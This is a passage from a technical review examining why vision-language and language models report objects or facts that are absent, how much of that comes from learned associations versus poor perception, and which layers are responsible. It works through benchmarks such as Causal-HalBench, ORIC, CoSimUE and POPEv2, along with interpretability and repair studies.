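Accuracy on the unchanged object fell for all nine models, by 1.8 to 8.1 points, as we would expect if the person had been helping the models recognise the skis. Accuracy on absent objects rose for all nine, by 0.2 to 10.2 points, but by less than 3 points for seven of them. LLaVA-NEXT wrongly reported 18.9% of the absent objects before the swap and 17.8% after it. With all nine models pooled, the swap removed about 19% of these errors, mostly from Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5. If we treat the 2,774 answers on each side of the swap as independent, the five smallest changes could be due to chance, although a question-by-question comparison might detect a real effect.

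### What the swap leaves in place

Xu and colleagues propose that object hallucination "primarily stems from" associations of this kind. A 19% reduction doesn't establish that, but it doesn't refute it either, because the swap removes only one of the objects associated with a snowboard. The bear still stands on skis in the snow, and skis and snow are both more strongly associated with a snowboard than a person is.

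Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a model reporting a snowboard in a random photograph without one are 1 to 100. Snow and skis together multiply the odds by 20, and a person multiplies them by another 1.25:

1/100 × 20 × 1.25 = 1/4.

The model therefore reports a snowboard 20% of the time. Replacing the person lowers the odds to 1 to 5, or a probability of 16.7%, so the swap removes a sixth of the errors. Without any of the associated objects, the error rate would be 1%, so association as a whole causes 95% of the errors. The real factors are unknown, but a single swap can have a small effect even when the whole scene has a large one.

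The swap also leaves the model's learned associations unchanged. It changes the cue that triggers them, but the arrow from C to Y remains. Measuring the total effect of the bias would require training two models that differ only in how often the objects co-occur in their training data, then comparing their errors.

Other features of the design could exaggerate the effect. Both CAC and AAC count a shift towards "no" as a sign of association. CAC rises when the model denies the skis more often, and AAC rises when it denies the snowboard more often, so both will rise if edited images simply make a model answer "no" more often. The enlarged outline may also cover part of the skis, and a model could then miss them because they are partly hidden. Replacing the skier with another skier, using the same outline and generator, would be a useful control because it would keep both the association and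 any damage from editing.

Xu and colleagues relied instead on a strong image generator, manual filtering and a check with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. In the edited region, the score for the original object fell from 26.5 to 22.4, and the score for the inserted object rose from 20.6 to 27.5. These scores confirm that the bear looks like a bear, but they don't measure whether the skis next to it are intact.

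When the researchers asked for captions, the swap seemed to increase errors. An invented object appeared in 29.0% of LLaVA-NEXT's captions across all images and in 38.8% of its captions for edited images, and the other six open models showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute the increase to association, which could lead a model to write "person" when it sees skis under a bear. But a model might also mistake a slightly odd bear for a dog, and the captions alone can't distinguish between these causes. The yes-or-no answers about absent objects moved in the opposite direction.

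### Are newer models more susceptible?

Xu and colleagues also suggest that newer models can be much more susceptible to association than older ones, perhaps because they learned from more data. In their example, Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3% of the inserted objects, while the older LLaVA-NEXT missed 6.8%.

The rest of the results don't support this reading. Qwen2.5-VL had smaller changes than LLaVA-NEXT on both other metrics, and wrongly reported only 2.4% of absent objects on the original images, compared with 18.9%. It missed 30.0% of the ordinary contextual objects in those images, slightly more than its rate for bears and other inserted objects that didn't suit the scene. A model that often answers "no" will miss many objects whether or not they suit the scene. InternVL2.5 is a better example, because it missed 11.1% of ordinary objects but 29.3% of inserted ones. Kimi-VL, from 2025, missed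 only 7.4% of inserted objects, though it had the largest change on absent ones.

The comparison of photographs with and without companions also shows no clear trend between older and newer models. With the companion present, the rate of wrong "yes" answers on MSCOCO was 13.5% for Qwen2-VL and 6.8% for the newer Qwen 3.5. On ImageNet, another collection of photographs, it was 12.1% for Qwen2-VL and 18.8% for Qwen 3.5. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, since the strongest companion can differ between models.

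### Absent objects that suit the scene

Another way to vary the association is to keep the same photograph and change the object in the question, as POPE did with its random and adversarial sets. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to objects that are present but seem out of place, and tested it on more recent models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL.

To find out-of-place objects, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a MSCOCO photograph, without the picture itself, and asked whether a smaller object was likely to be there. If GPT-5 answered "no" but the object was present, it became a candidate for a question. One example is a train in an office. To find absent objects that suit the scene, they took the most similar other photograph in the collection and used CLIP to rank the absent objects by how well they matched that photograph. For a kitchen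 scene, the top three were an oven, a microwave and a spoon. The final benchmark has 1,000 questions about each kind of object.

The clearest evidence comes from a comparison with randomly chosen objects:

| Model | Wrong "yes", random absent objects | Wrong "yes", absent objects that suit the scene | Present objects missed, random | Present objects missed, out of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 28.1% |
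| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.9% | 16.1% | 17.1% | 25.7% |
| InternVL3-9B | 2.2% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 31.2% |
| Emu3 | 2.7% | 18.8% | 32.8% | 51.3% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 14.5% | 47.0% | 4.5% | 8.4% |

If a model would make errors at the random rate anyway, 75% to 88% of the four language models' errors about scene-appropriate objects depend on the choice of object. This share is much larger than Causal-HalBench found, partly because the whole scene counts as context here.

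It also overestimates the role of association. CLIP picks objects that match the look of a similar photograph, so the questions mix associated objects with look-alikes. In one example, the photograph shows a cow and the question asks about a sheep. A model that answers "yes" may associate sheep with fields, or may have misidentified the cow. The results for Grounding DINO, which marks objects in images, also suggest an overestimate. Its error rate rose from 14.5% to 47.0%, but it doesn't generate text by predicting the next word, so it can't have the kind of language prior that captioning systems have. Its errors must come from resemblance or from associations learned from images.

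### Association compared with resemblance

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, tried to separate errors caused by co-occurrence, similarity and uncertainty. Their benchmark, CoSimUE, has a set of questions for each cause.

For the co-occurrence set, the researchers gave GPT-5 the description of an MSCOCO photograph, and it named three objects likely to appear with those mentioned. They added such objects to the description or swapped them in for others, and an image generator produced a new version of the photograph to match. For the similarity set, they kept the description and made small random changes to the picture to create things that are easy to confuse. The model answers each question about both versions of an image, and the right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. The main score, *pair accuracy*, counts a pair as correct only if both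 answers are correct, so a model that always answers "yes" gets zero.

| Model | Pair accuracy, co-occurrence | Pair accuracy, similarity | Uncertainty score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 83.4% | 89.1% | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.9% | 79.3% | 44.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 75.9% | 38.6 |
| Grok 4 | 70.4% | 79.3% | 58.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8% | 72.4% | 54.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 62.6% | 70.0 |

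All six models did worse on the co-occurrence pairs than on the similarity pairs, but only by 2 to 9 points. If we use the similarity pairs as a baseline for misperception and flaws in the edited images, association accounts for 9% to 34% of the failures on the co-occurrence pairs. This estimate is rough because each gap has a standard error of about 4 points, given the 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 similarity pairs that the published percentages imply. The two sets also contain different questions, and one set may be harder.

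Because exactly half of the right answers are "yes", we can use the overall accuracy and the share of "yes" answers to calculate how often each model invented an object and how often it missed one. Pair accuracy doesn't separate these two errors. By this calculation, the six models wrongly reported 9% to 29% of absent objects and missed 5% to 13% of present ones. Each model invented objects more often than it missed them.

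The uncertainty set consists of 100 questions that the picture can't settle, such as which city it shows or who owns the car. Six language models rated how uncertain each answer sounded. Models' uncertainty scores had little relation to their pair accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last of the six on pairs and first on uncertainty, while GLM-4.5, the best on pairs, scored below half on uncertainty. The raters judged only the wording, so a vague answer could score well even if the model hadn't noticed what was missing from the picture. Still, the results suggest that learned associations and a readiness to guess are separate problems.

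He and colleagues also compared model designs and concluded that larger and better-trained language models mainly reduce co-occurrence errors, while sharper image input mainly reduces similarity errors. This would fit the idea that the two kinds of error come from different parts of the model, but most of the differences are tiny. Moving LLaVA-1.6 from a language model with 7 billion parameters to one with 13 billion raised accuracy on co-occurrence pairs by 1.5 points, or five pairs, and left the similarity score unchanged. Giving LLaVA-1.5 a higher-resolution image encoder raised the co-occurrence score by 1.2 points and the similarity score by 3.1.

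Larger changes improved both scores. InstructBLIP gained 14.8 points on co-occurrence and 11.6 on similarity with a larger language model. LLaVA-1.6, which combines sharper images with better training data, scored 26.0 and 24.1 points higher than its predecessor. If errors from association and misperception were largely independent, we would not expect the two scores to improve together so closely. A likely explanation is that a model relies less on learned associations when it perceives the image more accurately.

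### Objects that are hard to see

Poor perception also has a large effect. On POPE, GPT-5 recognised 94.3% of large objects that were present but only 78.2% of small ones, a difference of 16 points. When Li and colleagues asked about out-of-place objects, GPT-5's recognition rate was 10 to 17 points lower than on POPE for objects in the same size group. The effects of size and context are therefore about equal for GPT-5. Size matters more for Qwen3-VL, lowering recognition by 15 to 16 points, while context lowers it by 10 to 12. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unusual context, rather than size, is the main source of difficulty.

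Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed *DO-Bench* to measure perception and prior expectations separately. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an unusual object and missing a typical one. To test perception, they asked about the unusual object again after cropping the picture, first to the object and its neighbours and then to the object alone. Most models missed fewer objects in the cropped pictures than in the full scene. Averaged over the two crops, GPT-5.2 still missed 12.5% of the objects, Claude Opus 4.6 11.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 7.3%. Expectations from the wider scene can't explain these errors, since the crops remove most or all of it.

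The benchmark's test of priors is less useful here because its "prior" is a sentence in the prompt, such as "I am certain there is no" followed by the object's name, in milder and stronger versions. A model that accepts this claim is deferring to the user, which has little to do with how often two objects appear together in training data. On this measure, the three commercial models scored between 81 and 91 out of 100, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 22. The plain question about the typical object that the researchers had removed is the condition most relevant to association, but the score averages it with the conditions that apply pressure.

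### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

Many errors are caused by both association and poor perception. In the example of the dim kitchen, the probability of a sink is 64%, so a model would report one, but it would not report one in an office on the same image evidence. If the kitchen photograph had been sharp enough to provide evidence of 100 to 1 against the sink, rather than 5 to 1, the probability would have been 8%. Changing either the room or the sharpness would therefore correct the error. A researcher who varied only the context would attribute all of the error to association, while one who varied only the image quality would attribute all of it to poor perception.

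Part of what looks like misperception may be an association that the image encoder has learned. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on an encoder's output, with no language model involved, and found that the classifiers recognised an object less well when the things that usually appear with it were missing. The average gap was about 6 points, similar to the gap for the complete Qwen2-VL model.

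It is more sensible to ask how many errors would disappear if the scene no longer suggested the object. For wrong "yes" answers about objects that suit a scene, the evidence supports a range from about a fifth to about three quarters, and half is a reasonable guess. The low end comes from Causal-HalBench, where replacing one object that often appears with the absent one removed 19% of the errors. The whole scene should matter more than one object, although a general shift towards "no" could have inflated the 19%. The high end comes from ORIC, where 75% of GPT-5's errors depended on the choice of object, though some of these were due to look-alikes. CoSimUE's 9% to 34% favours the lower half of the range, but its baseline is a random edit that leaves most of the scene intact, so it probably includes some effect of association too. None of these experiments gives a reliable share for ordinary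 captions, in which the model chooses what to mention.

Resemblance is probably the main alternative cause of error in recent models. On CoSimUE, the six leading models' failure rates on similarity pairs were 66% to 91% of their failure rates on co-occurrence pairs. Missing labels explain some of the apparent errors on MSCOCO photographs, particularly for objects that usually accompany a scene. A general tendency to answer "yes" matters much less than it used to. LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every POPE question in 2023, whereas GPT-5 wrongly reported only 3.9% of randomly chosen absent objects.

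## Where in the model does the association win over the image?

Learned associations may cause roughly half of the false "yes" answers about objects that suit a scene. Some researchers trace these errors to the output layer, others to components spread throughout the language model, and others to the words the model has already written. The location matters for repair because retraining one layer takes little compute but may only mask an error that arises earlier.

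The language model in such a system is a stack of layers, usually 28 to 48 in small open models. Every position in the input, whether an image patch or a word, has an internal state h, a long list of numbers that each layer updates in two steps. An attention block adds information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the output layer takes the state at the final position and compares it with a stored vector u(w) for each token w:

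z(w) = u(w) · h,

where z(w) is the token's logit.

### The case for the output layer

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered one object with a black rectangle in each of 500 photographs from the MSCOCO training set, which many vision-language models learn from. For their benchmark, POPEv2, they asked models whether the object was in the image, both with and without the rectangle. Nine of the eleven open models they tested correctly said the covered object was absent less than 70% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B did so 49% of the time, although it recognised 95.4% of the objects when they were visible.

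The researchers trained *linear probes* to test whether the model's internal states contained the information that the object was gone. A probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state, and training adjusts the weights until the sum separates two kinds of input, such as photographs with and without a dog. If the probe also works on new photographs, the state contains that information, whether or not the model uses it. Even in the last layer, probes on the image positions were correct for 94.92% of the covered objects, while the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" were correct for 80.79%. Li and colleagues concluded that the internal state is mostly accurate and that the output layer fails to turn it into the right answer.

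The evidence for this is thin. According to the supplement to the 2025 preprint of *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, the probe test used only one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one kind of object, dogs. Of the 177 test photographs, the probe got 168 right and the model got 143, a difference of 25.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the output layer. The probe that scored 94.92% averaged the states at the image positions, but the output layer receives only the state at the final position. The information could get lost on the way from one to the other. Probes on the text positions did even better, and these are closer to what the output layer receives, but they too averaged over several positions. The probes had another advantage. The model's choice between "yes" and "no" depends on

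z(yes) − z(no) = (u(yes) − u(no)) · h,

so the output layer is in effect a linear probe itself, but one that has to serve every object and every question. A probe trained only to find dogs should do better at finding dogs.

Li and colleagues also looked at the logits during captioning. In a photograph with a remote control, a bed and a person, the absent objects "TV" and "laptop" had higher logits than absent objects that rarely appear with a remote control. This is good evidence of association, but it doesn't show where in the model the association arises. The output layer computes every logit from the results of earlier layers, so an association from any earlier part of the model would also affect the logits.

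The black rectangle is a further problem because a model may be able to infer what it hides. In one photograph, a woman and a girl sit facing a covered laptop. A person might reasonably guess that the rectangle hid a laptop, or mistake the rectangle itself for a screen. This could help explain why Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters correctly denied 94.2% of the covered objects, while the version with 72 billion denied only 64.2%. The larger model may be better at working out what the rectangle hides. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that image processing matters more than the size of the language model, but both versions accept images at flexible resolution, so that feature can't explain the difference between them.

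### Retraining only the output layer

Li and colleagues then designed a repair, called Obliviate, that changes only the output layer, or about 2% of the model's parameters. They had each model write new captions for photographs from its training data and looked for objects that weren't in the original captions. They cut out the phrase that introduced each invented object, such as "and a dining table", and trained the output layer to minimise

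−Σ log p(correct text) + α Σ log p(invented phrases).

Reducing the first term makes the correct text more probable, and reducing the second makes the invented phrases less probable. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. In tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an α of 0.02 worked better than 0.01, while 0.05 sometimes made the model repeat itself.

The table shows results before and after this training. The recognition rates after training are calculated from the published F1 scores and shares of "yes" answers.

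| Model | Covered object correctly denied | Visible object recognised | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% → 84.2% | 95.4% → 82.0% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.0% → 77.4% | 94.4% → 83.8% | 44.7% → 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2% → 80.0% | 92.8% → 85.8% | 17.7% → 16.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 65.8% → 70.4% | 94.4% → 91.6% | 19.7% → 19.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% → 91.6% | 88.4% → 92.2% | 18.0% → 16.3% |
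| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8% → 90.4% | 96.2% → 92.2% | 15.7% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% → 90.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% | 15.4% → 15.2% |

Six of the seven models denied more of the covered objects after training, but the same six recognised fewer of the visible ones. Part of the gain is therefore a general shift towards answering "no". The models also really improved, since overall accuracy rose for all seven, by 0.6 to 10.9 points. In captions, the two LLaVA-1.5 models improved a lot and the others barely changed.

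Retraining only the output layer of LLaVA-NeXT-7B took 10 hours of GPU time. Retraining the whole model on the same objective took 26 hours and lowered the F1 score instead of raising it. This suggests that the output layer is a relatively safe place to intervene, but it doesn't show that the errors start there, because an output layer can learn to compensate for a bias in the states it receives.

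### Reading the middle layers

Researchers can also feed the state from a middle layer straight into the output layer to see which token would score highest if the model stopped there. This technique, the *logit lens*, needs no extra training, but it detects only information that is already in a form the output layer can use.

*FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure how far each block of LLaVA-1.5-7B pushed the model towards the right answer on 50 adversarial POPE questions. On the 10 questions that the model got wrong, the attention blocks still pushed towards the right answer by 0.8 logits in total, compared with 1.2 on the other 40. The feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 differed far more, pushing towards the right answer by 8.4 logits when the model was right and towards the wrong answer by 3.5 when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues conclude that these blocks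 are the source of the language prior.

Ten errors is a small sample, and in some of them the model may have missed an object rather than invented one. Some part of the model must have favoured each wrong answer, and a feed-forward block that did so may only have amplified an earlier mistake. A better test is to weaken the blocks and see whether the errors disappear. When the researchers did this at selected layers, F1 on the adversarial questions rose only from 84.2 to 84.6, and the share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%. We would expect a larger effect if these layers were the main source of the errors.

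In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) applied the logit lens to 200 POPE errors from each of three models. In 68% to 91% of the errors, the right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer. In LLaVA-1.5, nearly all of these cases were present objects that the model missed. When it invented an object, "no" almost never ranked first in the middle layers. The model may have reached the right answer for the missed objects and then lost it, or its middle layers may favour "yes" whatever the photograph shows. The evidence from the other two models is unclear. Zhang reports that "no" ranked first just as rarely, in under 5% of their false "yes" answers, but the paper's counts of error types imply about half (24 of 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 of 111 for InternVL3).

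Zhang also tested whether the middle-layer states control the answer, using *activation patching*, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Copying whole-layer states from correctly answered questions into runs that gave wrong answers corrected none of 50 errors for LLaVA, none of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL and at most one of 50 for InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the information is present but has no effect on the answer.

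The design can't support that conclusion, because each copied state came from a question with the opposite right answer. If the model had wrongly answered "yes", the copied state came from a run in which it had correctly answered "yes". The answer should therefore stay "yes" even if the copied state completely controls it.

### Components throughout the network

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used a more informative kind of patching. They gave five open models 1,000 adversarial POPE questions each and ran every question in several ways. In the clean run, the image was intact. In the corrupted run, they added so much random noise to the image's vectors that accuracy fell to chance. In each patched run, they kept the noise but restored a single attention or feed-forward block to its output from the clean run. The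 block's *indirect effect* is

IE = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted),

where Δ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If restoring a block raises Δ from 0.2 to 1.0, its indirect effect is 0.8, and the block passes on image information that favours the right answer.

The researchers then compared each block's effect on questions where the model correctly denied an absent object with its effect on questions where the model invented one. They assigned blocks with a clearly larger effect on correct answers to a "grounding pathway" and those with a clearly larger effect on errors to a "hallucination pathway". Depending on the model, 26 to 48 blocks belonged to one of the two pathways. The grounding blocks were mostly in the middle and late layers, and the hallucination blocks mostly in early layers and near the ends of the network. Their exact positions varied so much between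 models that two sizes of InternVL3 were no more alike than models from different developers.

The grounding blocks had a positive average effect, between 0.13 and 1.59, when a model answered correctly, and a negative one, between −0.07 and −1.08, when it invented an object. Liu and colleagues infer that the blocks which normally convey what is in the image had come to carry the false answer. But restoring a block tends to move the model back towards its answer in the clean run, which was wrong when the model invented an object. The sign would also reverse if the image encoder had represented skis as a snowboard, so the reversal isn't specific to association.

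The stronger evidence comes from damping the hallucination blocks, or multiplying their output by a number below one. On questions the researchers hadn't used to choose the settings, this reduced false "yes" answers by between 40% (LLaVA-v1.6) and 76% (Llama-3.2-Vision), and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. LLaVA's 40% is a drop from 5.0% to 3.0%, or about four answers. Damping the same number of randomly chosen blocks increased errors in all three models tested this way, and switching off the grounding blocks reduced every model to chance. Blocks well before the output layer therefore contribute to invented objects.

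However, accuracy can hide a decline in how well the model recognises objects that are present. Damping cut Llama's false "yes" answers by 14 percentage points, but since half of POPE's questions are about present objects, accuracy could stay level even if the model also missed 14 points more of those. As with Obliviate, some of the improvement may come from the model answering "no" more often.

Results on a second benchmark, AMBER, suggest that a general shift towards "no" isn't the whole explanation. With the same settings, damping reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the five models, but it meaningfully reduced errors about attributes in only two, by 17% and 23%. Such a shift should have reduced both kinds of error. Liu and colleagues suggest that invented objects and errors about relations both come from co-occurrence, while errors about attributes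 come from imprecise vision.

### The location depends on the task

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern when they studied colours in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They showed models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. Answers about the usual colour depended on 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), mostly in the second half of the network. Switching these heads off changed 68% to 96% of those answers from the remembered colour to the visible one, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the strawberry in the picture.

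Models therefore default to the image in this task. When asked for the usual colour, they often reported the visible one, and they answered correctly only 18% to 56% of the time. But the strawberry is in plain view, and the question asks for general knowledge. A model that adds a sink to its description of a dim kitchen has weak visual evidence and has not been asked for general knowledge, so the same heads may not be responsible.

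Visual information can take different routes within one model. In patching experiments on three model families, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that information about relations passes from the image through the words of the question to the final position, while information for recognising an object doesn't pass through those words. A location found with yes-or-no questions about objects may therefore not apply to other questions, let alone to captions.

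### How earlier words could prompt an invention

In an example from *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA described a person cutting a pizza "with a knife and fork", although neither utensil was in the photograph. The paper proposes that the word "knife" can make the model's internal state represent a fork, which the model then reports.

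Tan and colleagues' direct evidence doesn't support their claim very well. They trained a linear probe to estimate which objects LLaVA represented at each position, and showed its output for one conversation about a skateboarder. The photograph had no bench, but LLaVA mentioned two. The probe gave "bench" a high probability near the word "benches", and also at some of the image patches. Attention draws only on earlier positions, and the image comes before all the text, so the caption can't have affected the probe's output at those patches. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the error may have started when the model processed the image. Another problem is that they trained the probe to predict which objects LLaVA would mention. It may have learned that LLaVA tends to mention benches in such scenes, whether or not the internal state represents one.

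Their repair, COAD (Causal Object-Aware Decoding), supplies an independent opinion about the image. An object detector estimates the probability that each class of object is present, such as 0.89 for the pizza, 0.18 for a knife and 0.09 for a fork. A fine-tuned copy of the model receives these estimates as extra input, and COAD combines its logits with those of the original model:

(1 + α) × z(fine-tuned) − α × z(original).

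For captions, α is 1.5. If "fork" has a logit of 4 in the original model and 2 in the fine-tuned copy, the combined logit is 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 4 = −1. COAD thus amplifies any difference the fine-tuning and the detector made. The list of objects no longer depends on the earlier words, though the next word still does.

COAD reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 29.6% to 5.3%, but ran at less than half the original speed on a single GPU. The share was 10.8% with the fine-tuned copy alone and 18.1% with a version that lacked the detector's estimates. The estimates clearly help, but they would also help if the model had misperceived the image, so the result doesn't confirm that earlier words caused the inventions. The comparison also doesn't include a count of the real objects mentioned, and some of the gain may come from saying less, as Lee found for other tuned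 models.

### The image's influence over a long caption

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, measured how much each generated token depends on the picture. They compared its probability p given the photograph with its probability p* given a version that was almost entirely noise:

d = (p − p*) / max(p, p*).

A token is "image-invariant" if d is between −0.25 and 0.25. In LLaVA's descriptions of 500 photographs, most tokens were image-invariant, including most of those that named invented objects. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) describes a similar pattern when the image is absent altogether, with most tokens' scores hardly changing and a few changing a lot.

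This is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears. Most of the tokens that named real objects were image-invariant too. A token can also depend on the image through the words before it. Once a caption contains the start of "Nintendo Wii", the model can complete the name without the picture, but it may have needed the picture to start it. Shen and colleagues also report that about 95% of invented objects were within three tokens of an image-invariant token, but chance could produce the same figure. If just 40% of tokens were image-invariant and scattered at random, the probability that at least one of the six nearest tokens was image-invariant would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%.

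The image's influence seems to fade as a caption gets longer. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the image's average effect per token fell from 0.39 in the first half of LLaVA's captions to 0.07 in the second half, and from 1.13 to 0.41 for Shikra, another open model. In the earlier example of a dim kitchen, giving the image only 0.07/0.39, or 18%, of its proper weight would raise the probability of a sink from 64% to 87%. This is only an illustration, because an average over all tokens doesn't measure the image's weight when the model names an object. Captions often end with general remarks about the mood of a scene, which need little visual evidence.

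Errors can also build up even if the image's influence doesn't fade. Suppose each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being absent while the caption is accurate, but a 15% chance once the caption contains an invented object, because that object suggests others. The tenth object then has an 8.7% chance of being absent, and a ten-object caption contains 0.70 inventions on average, compared with 0.50 if the chance stayed at 5%. Rohrbach and colleagues saw such a chain in 2018, when mentioning an absent cat led a model to mention an absent chair.

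Both explanations would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that invented objects tend to come late in an answer, but the answer's length itself isn't the cause. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped photographs to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for further details. Either change made invented objects appear earlier. They suggest that a model starts to invent objects when it has run out of things it recognises but continues towards a complete description. The order in which objects are described also matters. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that methods that use a word's position to detect invented objects work less well when the prompt asks for small objects first.

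Zheng and colleagues also used five different prompts to get descriptions of each photograph. Only about 30% of the invented objects they counted appeared under just one prompt. We would expect more variation if the inventions depended mainly on the exact wording of the caption so far. The scene itself probably has a steady influence, although the repetition could also come from words the captions share, such as "stove" and "counter" in five captions of the same kitchen.

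### What would settle the question

Earlier caption words can't explain errors on POPE, where the model answers before it has written anything. They could still add to errors in captions, whatever causes the first one. The output-layer and distributed accounts do conflict, because they disagree about whether the state that reaches the output layer is accurate when a model reports an object that isn't in the image.

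The distributed account has better support because it rests on interventions in five models, with controls, while the central comparison for the output-layer account uses 25 photographs of covered dogs. Some associations probably arise even earlier, since Hosseini and colleagues found them in an image encoder with no language model attached.

A decisive test would use realistic edits instead of black rectangles. One image could show a kitchen with the sink removed and the counter filled in, and another could show the same counter in an office. Researchers could train probes for many kinds of object on the final-position state after the last layer, which is the output layer's input. If the probes correctly detected no sink when the model answered "yes", the error would arise in the output layer. If they wrongly detected one too, the error would arise earlier. Researchers could then trace it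 by patching, that is, copying final-position states from the office run, where the model answers "no", into the kitchen run. The earliest layer at which this changed "yes" to "no" would show where the association had already determined the answer.

For captions, the test has to vary the words and the scene separately. The model would continue both "A kitchen with a stove and a" and "A room with a shelf and a" for each of the two edited photographs. The difference in the logit of "sink" measures the effect of the words when only the opening changes, and the effect of the scene when only the photograph changes. Repeating the test after 20 words and after 100 would show whether the effect of the words grows relative to that of the scene as the caption gets longer.

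## How do associations put false facts into answers and summaries?

Errors in text are easier to trace than errors about pictures. A language model receives the exact words of a question or document, so poor image quality can't explain its mistakes, and researchers can swap one name for another without altering the surrounding text. Such experiments give some of the clearest evidence that association causes false reports, though most used small or older models.

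### Adding up associations

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Olmo-7B, a small open model. A prompt describes a successful singer born in New York and ends with "He is El". "Elvis Crespo" would be a correct continuation. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes the model more likely to write "Elton John", because his name and the film often appear together. But Elton John wasn't born in New York, and the added sentence is, if anything, further evidence against him, since he wrote songs for the film and has presumably seen it.

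Sun and colleagues measure how strongly a phrase s in the input is associated with a phrase o in the output:

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in output | s in input) / P(o in output)].

Suppose a model mentions Elton John in 1 of 10,000 answers overall, but in 1 of 100 answers when the prompt mentions *The Lion King*. The ratio is 100, and the score is its natural logarithm, 4.6. A score of zero means the phrase makes no difference. The words of a phrase don't have to be next to each other in the prompt.

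If the phrases in a prompt act independently, their scores add up:

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s).

When two continuations are about equally common overall, the false one is more likely if its scores add up to more than the true one's. Suppose "New York" adds 2 to Elvis Crespo's total, "Lion King" adds 4.6 to Elton John's, and the other words add the same amount to both. Elton John's total is then 2.6 higher, which makes him about 13 times as likely.

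The independence assumption can't be strictly true, because the sum treats "Lion", "King" and "Lion King" as separate phrases, although "Lion King" never appears without the other two. If each had a ratio of 100, the formula would give Elton John a probability of 1/10,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 100, and a probability can't exceed 1. Sun and colleagues argue that a language model can represent each phrase almost separately, so each can have its own score. A model could then learn scores that avoid the double counting, but those scores would no longer equal Ψ. The rule's inventors present it as a picture of how true and false answers compete, and it is useful for that, but not for calculating error rates.

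They also developed a method to find the phrase behind an error. It creates 512 variants of the prompt by replacing some tokens with similar ones, then searches for the phrase that best predicts the false output. To test that phrase, which was half as long as the original prompt, they kept it and replaced the rest of the prompt with other text, some of it random. The false output came back 46.5% of the time for Llama-70B and 42.5% for Olmo-7B, averaged over seven kinds of task. With phrases found by the best existing methods, it came back 19.8% and 27.5% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from its web address alone and wrongly identified it as "Adam", a famous 2014 paper on training neural networks. It named "Adam" again when a similar address followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

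These rates are not adjusted for how often the false output would appear without the phrase. On a task about numbers, the phrases existing methods picked also reproduced the false output 51% to 64% of the time, so the model probably gives those answers often anyway. On biographies, where a particular wrong detail is unlikely to reappear by chance, the new method's rates were 29.0% and 17.3%.

Olmo's training data is public, so the researchers could also calculate what share of the documents containing a trigger phrase included the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the phrase reproduced the error, so it accounts for about half of the variation. Some of this correlation may reflect popularity rather than association, since a famous name appears in many documents and many answers regardless of the trigger.

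### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how facts that share most of their wording compete. In their example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answers "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" strongly affects the answer and "singer" affects it too little. They call this *knowledge overshadowing*. It can happen even if every sentence in the training data is true, because the model uses the answer from one fact to answer a question about another.

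Two ratios describe how uneven the competition is. The first is relative popularity,

P = m/n,

where m is the number of training statements about the common fact and n the number about the rarer one. With 1,000 statements about North Korea's leader and 10 about its singers, P is 100. The second is relative length,

L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens.

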